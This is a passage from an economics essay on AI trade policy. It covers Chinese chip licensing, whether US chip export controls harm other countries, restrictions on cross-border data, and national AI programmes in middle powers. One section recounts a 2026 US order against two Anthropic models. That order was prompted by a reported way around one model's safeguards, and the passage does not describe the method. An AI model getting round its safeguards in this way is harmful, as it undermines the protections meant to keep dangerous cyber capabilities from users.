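China's limits on buying foreign chips are a different sort of policy. Besides its order to state-funded data centres, the government requires import licences for the H200 and grants them case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. Each company is understood to have American permission for up to 100,000 chips, but must keep most of them outside mainland China. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own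 chip industry than rely on better Nvidia hardware.

This policy is probably not beggar-thy-neighbour by Rodrik's test. Chinese chipmakers gain practice and customers, and they would gain just as much if Nvidia sold the rejected chips to other buyers. Nvidia can do that while chips are scarce, and buyers in other countries may get their chips sooner. Chinese AI developers are harmed most, because they have to work with slower hardware. Foreign chipmakers would lose more if Chinese factories eventually became good enough to win their customers in other countries, but even then China's gain would come from having better factories.

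### Is denying chips to a rival beggar-thy-neighbour policy?

Chip controls are the hardest case because their main purpose is security. The argument for calling them beggar-thy-neighbour has four premises:

- The controls make Chinese AI weaker than it would otherwise be.
- The United States benefits only because Chinese AI is weaker.
- Whatever relative power the United States gains, China loses.
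- The controls also reduce income, because sellers lose customers and buyers go without chips.

If all four are true, the controls fit Rodrik's definition of a beggar-thy-neighbour policy, because the American benefit depends on harm to China and the world as a whole is worse off. If the controls do not weaken Chinese AI, they are a beggar-thyself policy, because American sellers bear a cost with no benefit to the United States.

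Defenders of the controls can question what "harm" means in the claim about American benefits. The United States might gain from a weaker Chinese army without gaining from worse Chinese hospitals. If it could deny chips to the army alone, it would keep the whole security benefit, so the damage to hospitals would be a side effect. Denying chips only to the army is difficult, because the same processor can be used to plan a missile strike or read an X-ray, and an army can get chips through a civilian company.

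But the American government's stated aims go beyond denying technology to China's military. According to the Congressional Research Service, they also include sustaining the American lead in AI and slowing China's development of competitive capabilities. In the January 2026 rule, BIS cited the need to maintain "technological superiority". A lead over Chinese industry depends on Chinese industry being behind. The condition that Chinese orders may not delay American ones is also unrelated to the Chinese army, since it gives American buyers priority for a scarce product, much as a rare-earth quota favours Chinese manufacturers.

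The claim that relative power is zero-sum leaves out other countries. Suppose a control costs American sellers 10 and Chinese developers 40, but also weakens China's army, which makes the United States safer by an amount worth 30. If China becomes less secure by the same amount, the United States gains 20, China loses 70 and the world is 50 worse off. But if China's neighbours also become safer, by an amount worth 60 to them, the world gains 10. The control would then not be a beggar-thy-neighbour policy, even though the American gain still depended on China's loss.

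People will also disagree about whether to count China's loss of 30. If its weaker army could no longer defend the country, that is a real loss to its people. If the army has lost only the ability to invade a neighbour, many would refuse to count the loss. If the 30 is left out, the neighbours would need to gain only 20 for the world to break even.

Third countries can lose as well. Data-centre operators in Singapore and Malaysia now need American permission to buy chips and may have to turn away Chinese customers. Their governments might value the extra security, but nobody asked them whether it justified the restrictions.

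Rodrik accepts export restrictions on security grounds if governments aim them narrowly at the stated danger and don't use them to punish other countries. By this standard, a control on chips for a weapons laboratory is easier to defend than one that governments relax in exchange for a fee or magnets. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls*, a review of 2025 and early 2026, found that the United States was increasingly using its controls as a foreign-policy tool rather than mainly for security.

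### What the controls achieve and cost

The H200 shows how hard it is to measure the effect of an export control. In July 2026, six months after the American government opened the way for sales, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). American conditions explain only part of the shortfall, since China was refusing most deliveries.

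The controls have also failed to keep restricted chips from Chinese developers. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese AI model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which American companies may not sell to China. Export lawyer Dan Fisher-Owens thinks some of this training may have happened in data centres outside China. BIS now says that such arrangements were already restricted, but Morrison Foerster considers its reading of the earlier law contestable. The new rule on data centres can stop companies from renting chips openly, but smuggling needs a separate remedy.

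Enforcement can be slow. In July 2025 the American company Cadence pleaded guilty to selling chip-design software to a Chinese military university between 2015 and 2021, and paid about $213 million. The university had been on the Entity List since 2015, so it could use the software for years before the penalty.

The controls may still have slowed Chinese developers. A company that rents chips abroad through intermediaries may pay more and get fewer of them than one that can buy them directly. Measuring the slowdown would require estimating what Chinese developers would have built with free access to chips. A Chinese model's good performance is not enough to determine this, because the same model might have been better, or come out earlier, with more chips.

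The long-run effect of the controls is uncertain because Chinese firms are developing substitutes. In May 2025 BIS judged that Huawei had developed its Ascend AI chips in violation of American controls. Huawei learns more as the controls force more Chinese customers to buy these chips. Chinese firms can also package several older chips together to get more performance, though some experts think that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, still limits them.

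Estimates of the cost to American sellers differ widely. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. Kress said that the rules wouldn't hurt overall revenue because other customers were waiting for newer chips. Both could be partly right, since a chip that Nvidia can't sell for use by a Chinese company in Malaysia may go to a customer in Texas.

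Spare factory capacity affects how much the world loses from an export control, as well as how much Nvidia loses. When factories are running at full capacity, a control mostly changes who gets the chips, and the world loses only the difference between what they were worth to the Chinese buyer and to the new one. When factories have spare capacity, some chips never get made and the loss is larger. The loss may therefore be small during a shortage and grow once supply catches up.

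### When the controls reached AI models

In June 2026 the United States used export controls against one of its own AI developers. Anthropic had just released two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos was very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and Fable was a version of it with safeguards meant to keep ordinary users from using those abilities.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which lets BIS impose a licence requirement on a single company without writing a general rule. The letter required a licence before any foreign person, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model. The company could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut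 both models down for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the letter gave no details of the danger. Officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method worked in only one case, and that it believed people could get similar results from other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which faced no such controls. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a fair process set out in law and on technical grounds.

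Many critics doubted the official reason for the order. The administration had been in dispute with Anthropic since the company sought to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that this dispute was the real motive. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, couldn't tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution. Others thought the company had brought the order on itself. Anthropic had described Mythos as too dangerous to release broadly, and the security researcher Peter Girnus argued that the government had eventually acted on that warning.

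The legal basis was also weak. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner counts as an export even inside the United States. But a model's answers don't exist until someone asks for them, and a Harvard Law Review essay points out that the Bureau of Industry and Security has said that potential access alone is not a release. The Biden administration had created a control category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025.

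In late June the department let Anthropic supply some trusted partners. It then withdrew the letter after the company agreed to further safeguards, and Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. Michael Aaron Cody's *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) attributes the reversal to the difficulty of restricting one company's models while comparable ones remained on sale.

The order was not a beggar-thy-neighbour policy in its effects, whether or not the danger was real. If it was real, the order protected people everywhere from cyberattacks, and the benefit didn't depend on foreigners being worse off. If it was exaggerated, Anthropic and American users lost along with everyone else. The order would have come closer to a beggar-thy-neighbour policy if Anthropic had been able to block only foreign users, because American firms would then have kept a tool that their foreign competitors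 had lost. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) predicts that such restrictions will help Chinese developers win foreign customers, which would harm the United States itself.

The order made no exception for nationals of allied countries such as Britain. Ball found it absurd that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would keep its best models from Britain. Partner governments had protested in 2025 against the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have exempted 18 countries from chip licensing and capped sales to most others. The June order gave them a new concern by showing that Washington could cut off a finished service within hours.

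The administration has since kept much of this power without a formal licensing law. The June executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of vetted customers. Adam Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). By October the government had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether it barred developers from sharing them with foreign governments. That month Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said that export controls could keep AI laboratories in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

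## Restrictions on data crossing borders

The American order against Anthropic kept two finished models from foreigners. Far more governments restrict the data that developers train models on and that customers send to them. Most of these rules are meant to protect privacy or help regulators, but they can still hamper foreign AI.

### Localisation, conditions, bans and closed pools

Data localisation requires companies to store or process data inside the country where they collected it. *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (OECD/WTO, 2025) describes three degrees of it. The mildest requires a local copy but lets companies keep other copies abroad, as Sweden does with accounting records. A stricter form lets data leave only on conditions set in advance. Australia, for example, keeps electronic health records in the country but lets patients and registered doctors consult them from overseas.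 The strictest form bans transfers except those that officials approve case by case.

Conditional transfer rules let companies choose where they store data but set terms for sending it abroad, such as a contract that guarantees its protection. If no company can meet the terms, the rules have the same effect as localisation. A ban on selling data to named countries still allows trade with all others. Governments can also set up data pools, which many organisations contribute to and use, and restrict them to domestic users.

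### What four governments require

The EU lets personal data leave under certain conditions. Under its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), companies can send personal data freely to any country whose protection the European Commission has judged adequate, meaning "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own, according to Rijo's *Explaining data adequacy* (2026). The European Data Protection Board gives an opinion on each decision and representatives of the member states must approve it, according to the Commission's *Adequacy decisions*. In January 2026 the Commission adopted a decision for Brazil, adding to 16 existing ones, Duball reports in *Brazil, EU finalize adequacy agreement*. A developer in São Paulo can now receive European customer records as easily as one in Paris, though both still need a legal ground for training on them. A developer in India, which has no adequacy decision,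 needs approved contract clauses or another safeguard to receive the same records.

The decision for the United States covers only companies that join a scheme called the Data Privacy Framework, which had more than 3,700 participants in November 2026. European courts struck down two earlier versions. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) describes the latest threat, a US Supreme Court ruling that upheld President Trump's removal without cause of a member of the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that enforces the scheme. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, by the privacy group noyb, argues that the ruling has major implications because the scheme depends on the agency's independence. EU and US officials say that nothing has changed in practice. A separate challenge is before the EU's highest court.

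China combines localisation with official reviews. Operators of critical infrastructure must store "important data" in the country, and since September 2022 companies have needed a government security assessment to export certain kinds and volumes of data. A March 2024 revision relaxed the rules, so most companies now need an assessment only if they export important data, personal data on more than a million people in a year, or sensitive data on more than 10,000. A foreign developer that wants to train on its Chinese customers' records may therefore need permission. Aaronson found that some foreign firms still didn't understand what counted as important data after the revision.

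India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 reverses the EU's approach by letting companies send personal data, without a special contract, to any country the government has not restricted. Rules issued in November 2025 also let the government bar designated large companies from sending specified data abroad. A foreign developer can use Indian data for now if it meets the law's other conditions, but it could lose access later.

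The United States has no general privacy law, but it restricts sales of sensitive data to adversaries. A US Department of Justice rule, in force since April 2025, covers bulk health, financial, genetic, biometric and location data, among other types. The department's *Data Security* page describes the rule as "effectively export controls" and lists rivals' development of AI among the dangers. The rule applies to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba, according to CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*, a guide for university researchers. American companies may not sell such data to buyers there, and must meet security requirements before giving access to suppliers, employees or investors tied to those countries. They must also make foreign partners promise not to pass the data on, according to Morrison Foerster's *An Unprecedented Cross-Border Data Regulatory Regime*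 (2025).

The American rule can apply to a trained model as well as to the data it was trained on. The law firm Jackson Lewis quotes an official example in which the American subsidiary of a company based in a country such as China trains a chatbot on Americans' health data. If the chatbot can reproduce that data, the subsidiary may not license the chatbot to its parent. A developer must therefore check what training data its model can reproduce, as well as where it stores the records.

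### Do AI models need foreign personal data?

Aaronson argues that developers want data from many countries because it makes their models more accurate and representative. A restriction makes a model worse only if the developer would have used the blocked data and can't find a good substitute.

This is often doubtful for general language models, which learn mostly from public web pages, books and computer code, and increasingly from material that companies produce for training. Developers can usually copy a public web page without anyone seeking export approval in its home country, although privacy and copyright law may limit how they use it. Transfer rules may have more effect on developers who also train on users' conversations, which can be very personal.

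The cross-border data that matters most to these models may not be personal. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, reports that American firms are selling Chinese laboratories data built for AI training, and urges the government to stop the sales. A privacy rule would do little to prevent them if the data consists of, say, worked maths problems.

Personal data is harder to replace in medicine, speech recognition and fraud detection. A system trained on patients in a few rich countries may miss signs of disease that look different elsewhere. If a country withholds its patients' scans, foreign developers lose useful data, but the country's own patients may suffer most when its hospitals buy systems trained without them.

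Rules on personal data can also keep other data from crossing borders. In the OECD/WTO survey, 70 per cent of businesses said it would be costly to separate their data by type or place of origin. A company that can't tell which of its records are personal may keep all of them in the country.

Restrictions also affect the use of AI after training, because an online service may need to send each request to a data centre abroad. Sun and Trefler, cited in the OECD/WTO report, found that adopting AI raised the number of foreign users tenfold, but the effect was half as large in countries with strong restrictions. They measured restrictions with an OECD index that also covers other barriers to digital trade, so data rules may not explain the whole difference.

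### What the restrictions cost

The OECD and WTO estimated the costs in three steps, starting with a 2022 survey of 85 businesses in 32 economies. On average, these firms expected a local storage requirement to raise their data-management costs by 16 per cent, and such a requirement combined with a ban on transfers to raise them by about 55 per cent.

The second step used trade statistics to estimate how much stricter rules reduce exports. Replacing standing safeguards with case-by-case permission would add about 12 per cent to the cost of exporting data and information services, but less than 2 per cent to the cost of exporting computer equipment. Safeguards can also increase sales by making customers trust foreign firms more, and the surveyed firms estimated this gain at 12.5 to 13.5 per cent on average.

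Finally, the two organisations put these estimates into a model of the world economy based on 2017 data. The table shows the percentage changes in world income (GDP) and exports.

| If all countries adopted this policy | World GDP | World exports |
|---|---|---|
| No rules on data transfers | −0.91 | −2.12 |
| Transfers allowed with safeguards | 1.77 | 3.60 |
| Case-by-case permission between rival blocs | −0.94 | −1.76 |
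| Case-by-case permission for all transfers abroad | −4.53 | −8.45 |
| No data localisation | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| A local copy of all data | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Local storage and a transfer ban in finance, telecoms and computer services | −0.56 | −0.95 |
| Local storage and a transfer ban in all industries | −4.63 | −8.49 |

The large losses come from stopping data transfers, while duplicating storage costs little by itself. Duplication would raise total costs by less than 0.4 per cent in every industry the OECD and WTO list, since data management is a small part of most firms' spending. In the table's row for this scenario, world income rises slightly because countries with stricter rules would have to relax them. The report's summary instead gives a fall of less than 0.1 per cent, but both figures are close to zero.

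Trust is the least certain part of the model. Removing all transfer rules lowers world income only because the loss of trust outweighs the savings. That result depends on what a small group of firms expected, and about a third of them said they didn't know what the benefits were. If customers care less about safeguards than these firms think, the world could gain from removing the rules.

The model also leaves out economies of scale and network effects, which supporters of data restrictions rely on when they argue that protection will strengthen a domestic industry. It does not measure whether AI systems trained on less varied data perform worse. The OECD and WTO present their figures as illustrations of how the effects work, not as precise measurements of current policy.

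Their results suggest that low-income countries, many of which have strict localisation rules, would gain more than 1 per cent of GDP if all countries dropped such rules, compared with 0.18 per cent for the world as a whole. If every country instead allowed transfers with safeguards, high-income countries would gain about 0.5 per cent, largely because poorer countries would relax their rules. Current restrictions therefore seem to do some harm to foreigners, but much more to the poorer countries that impose them.

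### Why large cloud providers may gain

Localisation can raise cloud prices if it drives smaller providers out of a market. Suppose complying costs any provider $60 million a year. A provider with 3 million customers in the country would pay $20 per customer, while one with 100,000 would pay $600. Aaronson notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft can spread such costs more easily than smaller rivals. A rule meant to reduce dependence on American companies could therefore increase it, unless the government also favours domestic suppliers.

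Whether customers then pay more depends on how hard the remaining providers compete. The OECD/WTO survey asked about firms' total data-management costs, so it can't show how much of any increase came from cloud prices. Eight per cent of respondents said storage rules combined with transfer bans would keep them out of some markets, which would leave customers there with fewer suppliers.

### Privacy, surveillance and harm to neighbours

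Rodrik does not count data localisation, or even national internet walls, as beggar-thy-neighbour policy. If a government uses these measures to protect privacy, its citizens benefit whether or not a foreign firm loses business. If it only wants to create work for local data centres, its own companies pay for the extra storage.

Aaronson argues that privacy rules can distort trade even if nobody intended them to. This does not contradict Rodrik, whose test is stricter. Some officials have also openly said they want an advantage. Aaronson quotes Thierry Breton, then an EU commissioner, as saying in 2020 that European data would be used "for European companies in priority".

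Withholding data to give domestic developers an advantage comes closer to Rodrik's definition of a beggar-thy-neighbour policy than restricting most other inputs does. When a country exports less of a rare metal, its own factories have more to use. Data isn't used up when it is shared, so domestic developers get no extra scans when a hospital refuses to send its scans abroad. Unless secrecy has some value of its own, they gain only because their foreign competitors have fewer scans.

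Secrecy has value when it protects privacy. Once data is abroad, a foreign government may read it, and the owner may have no effective way to object. This concern is behind the case now before the EU's highest court that challenges American intelligence agencies' bulk collection of data. The American rule on sensitive data is based on a similar fear of Chinese and Russian spying.

Keeping data at home makes it easier for the home government to read. American officials raise this objection to Russia's localisation law, and it applies to any country with weak limits on its police and security services. Foreign governments may still get the data too, since American law can oblige American cloud companies to hand over data they hold abroad. Strong encryption and independent courts may protect people better than local storage does. About 70 per cent of firms in the OECD/WTO survey doubted that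 localisation improved privacy, security or innovation, or were unsure whether it did, although firms that bear the cost have a reason to be sceptical.

### A health-data pool closed to foreign developers

The EU is setting up "data spaces" in which organisations share data by industry. Aaronson says they are supposed to be open to everyone but are designed to serve EU entities. In an invented example, a government builds a pool of hospital scans and must decide whether to let foreign developers train diagnostic systems on it. All figures are gains or losses compared with having no pool.

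| | Closed pool | Open pool |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at home | 30 | 45 |
| Developer at home | 25 | 5 |
| Cost of building the pool | −20 | −20 |
| **Home country** | **35** | **30** |
| Patients abroad | 15 | 35 |
| Developers abroad | −10 | 5 |
| **Other countries** | **5** | **40** |
| **World** | **40** | **70** |

Even a closed pool leaves other countries slightly better off than no pool, because their patients can use the new system. But closing an open pool makes the home country 5 better off and the others 35 worse off. The home country gains only because foreign competitors can't use the data, so excluding them is a beggar-thy-neighbour policy, even though creating the pool is not. If competition left the home developer with 15 instead of 5, an open pool would bring the home country 40, and closing it would be a beggar-thyself policy.

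The government could do better by charging for access. Foreign developers lose 15 if they are excluded, so they would accept a fee of 10. The home country would then get 40, and the others 30.

Privacy is a reason to control how developers use the scans, but hardly a reason to choose developers by nationality, since a domestic company can also leak records. The government could require all developers to train their systems on secure government computers, and check that no finished model reproduces patients' data. National security can justify excluding users from particular countries. In an example from the American rule, reproduced by CustomsMobile, a research institute charges for access to a database of human genomes, and the rule can bar it from giving access to researchers from the six listed countries. A ban on all foreigners would need a stronger reason, because it would also exclude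 developers in allied countries.

Restrictions on sharing medical data across borders do the most damage when a disease is rare. If 500 people in 20 countries have a disease and no country shares its data, developers in each country have on average 25 cases to learn from, which may be too few to train a useful system anywhere.

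## National AI programmes in countries without leading developers

Most countries have too little money and computing power to develop frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models of the day, on their own. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* uses the term "middle powers" for countries that have capable institutions and industries but cannot develop frontier AI. South Korea, Japan and Britain fit this description. Their governments can buy foreign AI, build their own or pool resources with others.

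### What each choice costs

| Choice | Main costs | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Buy access to a foreign model | Fees, and the work of adapting offices and factories | The developer and its home government |
| Run a free foreign model on domestic computers | Chips, electricity and engineers | Chipmakers, and whoever publishes the next version |
| Build a national model | The same, plus researchers and a new training run for each generation | Chipmakers |
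| Build a model with other countries | A share of those costs, plus slow negotiations | Chipmakers and partner governments |

Buying is the quickest way to get the best models. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Chatham House, a British think tank, describes a closer relationship it calls "alignment", in which a country ties itself to one superpower's technology. The country avoids the cost of developing AI and managing many suppliers, but it has few options if the superpower's priorities change, and it may have to accept standards its own citizens dislike.

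Trying to match the leading developers is the most expensive choice. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), five American companies expect to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure.

### South Korea, the EU and Japan

South Korea has tried hardest to build a national model. The government launched its project in June 2025, aiming for at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. It chose five teams and has been eliminating them in rounds. The three that remained in August 2026 each receive the use of chips that would cost about 40 billion won ($30 million) to rent for six months, according to An (2026), in a Korean-language report for iNews24.

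The project has produced usable models, though South Korea's best are still behind the best American and Chinese ones. The government has also found it hard to pick winners. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that the government eliminated the start-up Motif even though it scored 47 on an independent index of model performance, while the other three teams scored 37, 35 and 31. Benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, and experts and users awarded the rest. A vice-minister said that Motif's technology was world-class but that evaluators had found its model less usable than the others.

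South Korea's government now plans a programme for frontier models, separate from its sovereign model project, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) from March 2027. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes two academics who doubt that the country needs both. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to switch to the frontier model if it succeeds. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to state its goal clearly, because "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different", and to avoid paying twice for the same datasets.

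The EU is paying for computing power and leaving the choice of models to the companies that use it. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven of the gigafactories described earlier. It offered up to €10 billion of EU and national money and hoped for at least €20 billion from private investors. Brookings expects the first sites to open around mid-2028, so the programme has no results yet.

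Japan has chosen a narrower field, and its government selected Noetra, a venture with 44 investors, to develop models for robots, factories and transport. Noetra plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips, a first general model around the 2028 financial year and a model for robots around 2030. Japanese manufacturers have decades of data from their production lines, which foreign developers can't easily get. But China accounted for 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, so Japan will also face a strong competitor in this field. Brookings thinks Japan should concentrate on hospitals, power grids and other systems whose buyers care more about security and legal control than about price.

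### Favouring domestic suppliers in public purchasing

Governments can support domestic AI by buying it as well as by subsidising it. According to Omaar's *AI Sovereignty Makes Everyone Weaker*, an article for the American think tank Center for Data Innovation, Britain's plan for public computing treats American companies as partners. But if two foreign services are equally secure and capable, the plan favours the one that is located in Britain and fits national goals.

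The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which the European Commission published in June 2026, would make public bodies consider criteria other than price when they buy innovative cloud and AI systems. Brookings doubts that the draft would change many decisions, and would prefer governments to commit a fixed share of their purchases in areas such as defence and telecommunications. A supplier with a guaranteed contract can borrow against it and gains data from early use. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on purchases, compared with €10 billion for the gigafactories, though only a small part of this €2 trillion could go to AI.

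Requiring AI services to run in domestic data centres does little to protect a country from losing access to them. When an American company runs a data centre in Manchester, British firms get building and maintenance work, but the American government can still order the company to stop serving British customers. A government worried about losing access would have to ask who controls the service, whether it could keep running the software without the supplier, and how quickly it could switch to another supplier.

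Preferences also cost less if several countries share them. Suppose the cheapest American system costs £100 million, a Japanese one £110 million and a British one £120 million. If Britain insists on a British supplier, it pays £20 million extra. If Britain and Japan open such contracts to each other's firms, as Brookings recommends for middle powers, Britain pays £10 million extra and the Japanese firm gains customers. The American supplier loses the sale either way, and so would a cheaper supplier in any other country outside the arrangement.

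### Protectionism or insurance?

Omaar regards all of this as protectionism, whether governments want to make AI themselves or dictate the terms on which foreign AI operates. Omaar argues that keeping servers at home doesn't make them secure, and that a company must obey national privacy law wherever its servers are. Local equipment may be more exposed to supply-chain disruption than a foreign cloud service. If security doesn't justify the rules, their remaining purpose is to help domestic firms at foreign firms' expense. Each country then duplicates what others already have, and democracies together become weaker competitors to China.

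Omaar also blames the United States. Its tariffs make other countries' restrictions look like self-defence, and it tends to offer them a choice between being customers of the United States and customers of China. Firms interviewed for a British government study worried about trade disputes and about access to American cloud services and the price of those services. For these reasons, some wanted Britain to develop its own AI.

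The argument about server location is convincing, but it doesn't cover the risk that a foreign government will stop a supplier from providing its service. Omaar wrote before the American government forced the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026. A hospital that relied on one of them would have needed a substitute at once.

A national substitute for foreign AI is worth its cost if the expected loss it prevents is larger. As a rough example, suppose that losing foreign AI would cost a country $40 billion, and that the chance of this is 5 per cent a year. The expected loss is $2 billion a year. A national model that could prevent half the loss would save an expected $1 billion a year, so it would be worth having at $600 million a year.

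A country may already have a cheaper substitute for a national model. If a free foreign model costs $100 million a year to run on domestic computers and could do 40 per cent of the work, it would save $800 million. Adding a $600 million national model would save only another $200 million, so it would waste money. If the free model could do only 10 per cent of the work, the national model would save another $800 million and would be good insurance. But a small country may not be able to build a model much better than the free ones.

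South Korean and Japanese models would still depend on Nvidia's chips. However, chips already installed should keep working, so a ban on chip exports would hurt more slowly than the loss of an online service. Brookings suggests that governments keep a stock of advanced chips, retain free models as a fallback, and design systems that can move between suppliers.

These calculations cover only the insurance value. A national programme may also train engineers or produce models that work better in the local language. But each programme also takes scarce chips and researchers that could have done something new.

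### The case for pooling

Countries can avoid much of the duplication between national programmes by building a shared substitute for the leading developers' models. If training a model costs $600 million a year, six countries that split the cost equally each pay $100 million. Each country can keep a full copy of the finished model, so the others can't take it away, but a country that falls out with the others might not get the next version.

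Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea share large training runs, computing power and testing, while each country controls how it uses the results. Countries and companies would get access in proportion to what they contributed, and major spending would need a large majority rather than unanimity. The effort would focus on industrial AI and cost several hundred billion dollars over several years. Brookings acknowledges that the funding now expected is only tens of billions.

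Europe has both succeeded and failed at such projects. The aircraft maker Airbus had its own capital, responsibility for delivering a product, and customers with binding orders. Gaia-X, an attempt to build a European data and cloud network, had little capital, and no single organisation was responsible for delivering a product. It never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies.

A joint AI project would be harder than a joint aircraft project in at least one way, because the partners depend on a country that may oppose it. Brookings cites a Reuters report on a draft letter from the American State Department about Pax Silica, an American-led group for AI supply chains whose 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and the EU. Under the draft, governments could not combine membership with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. Reuters could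 not establish whether the department would send the letter. *Away from the AI superpower arms race* (Liu, 2026) recommends smaller coalitions of trusted countries with complementary strengths, which may be easier to agree on. The columnist Gideon Rachman is more pessimistic, arguing in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse.

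### Which strategies hold up in different futures

The value of a national model depends on how far free models fall behind the best ones, which nobody can predict. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) calls this gap the "frontier premium" and combines it with the speed of progress to describe four possible futures.

| | Free models are nearly as good as the best | The best models are far ahead |
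|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| **Fast progress** | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

If free, downloadable models stay close to the best, a country gains most by putting AI to use, and fast progress makes this more urgent. A government that spent the money on a national model instead would get little that its firms could not already download. Losing access to foreign AI services would do limited damage, because firms could switch to the free models.

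In Chokepoint World, the leading developers prevent others from copying their models, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. The United States would then have the means and motive to restrict foreigners' access to the best models. A country that had learned to use AI well but not to build it would be in danger. A national model would be little help if it were far behind, and even one that several countries built together would have trouble keeping up.

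Winter-Levy and co-authors conclude that the most robust strategy for middle powers is to control something the AI supply chain needs. Such control has some value in almost every future, and is most valuable where AI threatens these countries most. The United States would hesitate to cut off a country whose machines or materials its own chip industry depends on. Europe, Japan and South Korea already supply circuit-printing equipment, specialised materials and high-bandwidth memory.

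This strategy need not harm anyone. A country that makes an essential machine and sells it freely helps its customers, and trade continues if mutual dependence keeps both sides from restricting it. But if the country carries out a threat to stop exports, it behaves like the rare-earth exporter in the earlier example. Brookings therefore advises against using such positions to apply pressure, though it hopes mutual dependence will encourage restraint.

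Governments don't always know what they have to bargain with. Liu and Turobov examined 117 policy documents and found that about a third of all references to the supply chain concerned four of its 137 elements, including public investment and national datasets. A third of the elements appeared in none of the documents.

Countries without such a position could try to make themselves valuable as customers. Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that they host data centres in return for guaranteed access, use frontier AI widely, and buy shares in its developers. A developer would then lose more by cutting them off. But Anthropic's commercial interests did not stop the American government from forcing the June 2026 withdrawal. Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, objects that tying European industry to American developers would deepen Europe's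 dependence. Buying from China as well would provide a second supplier, but some people in China also see such sales as a way to gain influence. Wang, in *In the age of AI sovereignty anxiety*, reports that a Chinese academic urged Beijing to make its products indispensable to middle powers.

### How AI could affect incomes by 2040

The best evidence on whether a country needs its own AI industry comes from simulations in the WTO's *World Trade Report 2025*, which adds an AI industry to a model of world trade. In the model, AI takes over some tasks from workers, raises productivity and makes trade cheaper by easing translation, logistics and compliance with rules. The table shows the percentage by which AI raises each group's real income between 2025 and 2040, compared with the model's baseline.

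| Scenario | Low-income countries | Middle-income | High-income | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps between countries persist | 7.6 | 10.6 | 13.7 | 12.0 |
| Digital infrastructure improves | 11.0 | 12.4 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| Infrastructure and use of AI catch up | 15.3 | 14.1 | 12.4 | 13.2 |
| Production of AI catches up | 11.0 | 12.5 | 12.2 | 12.2 |

In the scenario with better infrastructure, countries that start behind close half the gap in digital infrastructure and related policies. In the scenario where they also catch up in using AI, they close part of the gap with the best region in productivity at the tasks AI performs. This helps poor countries a great deal, but catching up in producing AI adds almost nothing to the gain from better infrastructure.

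Countries without leading AI developers can still benefit from AI, according to the WTO, because they can import AI services and because most of the benefit comes from other industries that use AI. The AI industry itself is projected to reach only about 2 per cent of world output by 2040. If gaps in AI use persist, net exporters of AI gain 13.8 per cent and importers 10.7 per cent. If use catches up, the gains are nearly equal, at 13.6 and 13.0 per cent.

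World trade grows by 34 to 37 per cent, depending on the scenario. Low-income countries' exports rise by 24 per cent if the gaps persist and by 32 per cent if they catch up in using AI.

These results support Leicht and Ball's advice to concentrate on using AI, but they depend on countries being able to buy it. The scenarios include no sudden cut-offs, so they don't measure the value of a domestic industry as insurance. The scenario for producing AI is also a weak test, because it makes a country's AI industry more productive relative to the country's other industries but doesn't raise it to the level of the world's leaders. Hosting the industry would matter more if AI grew to much more than 2 per cent of output.

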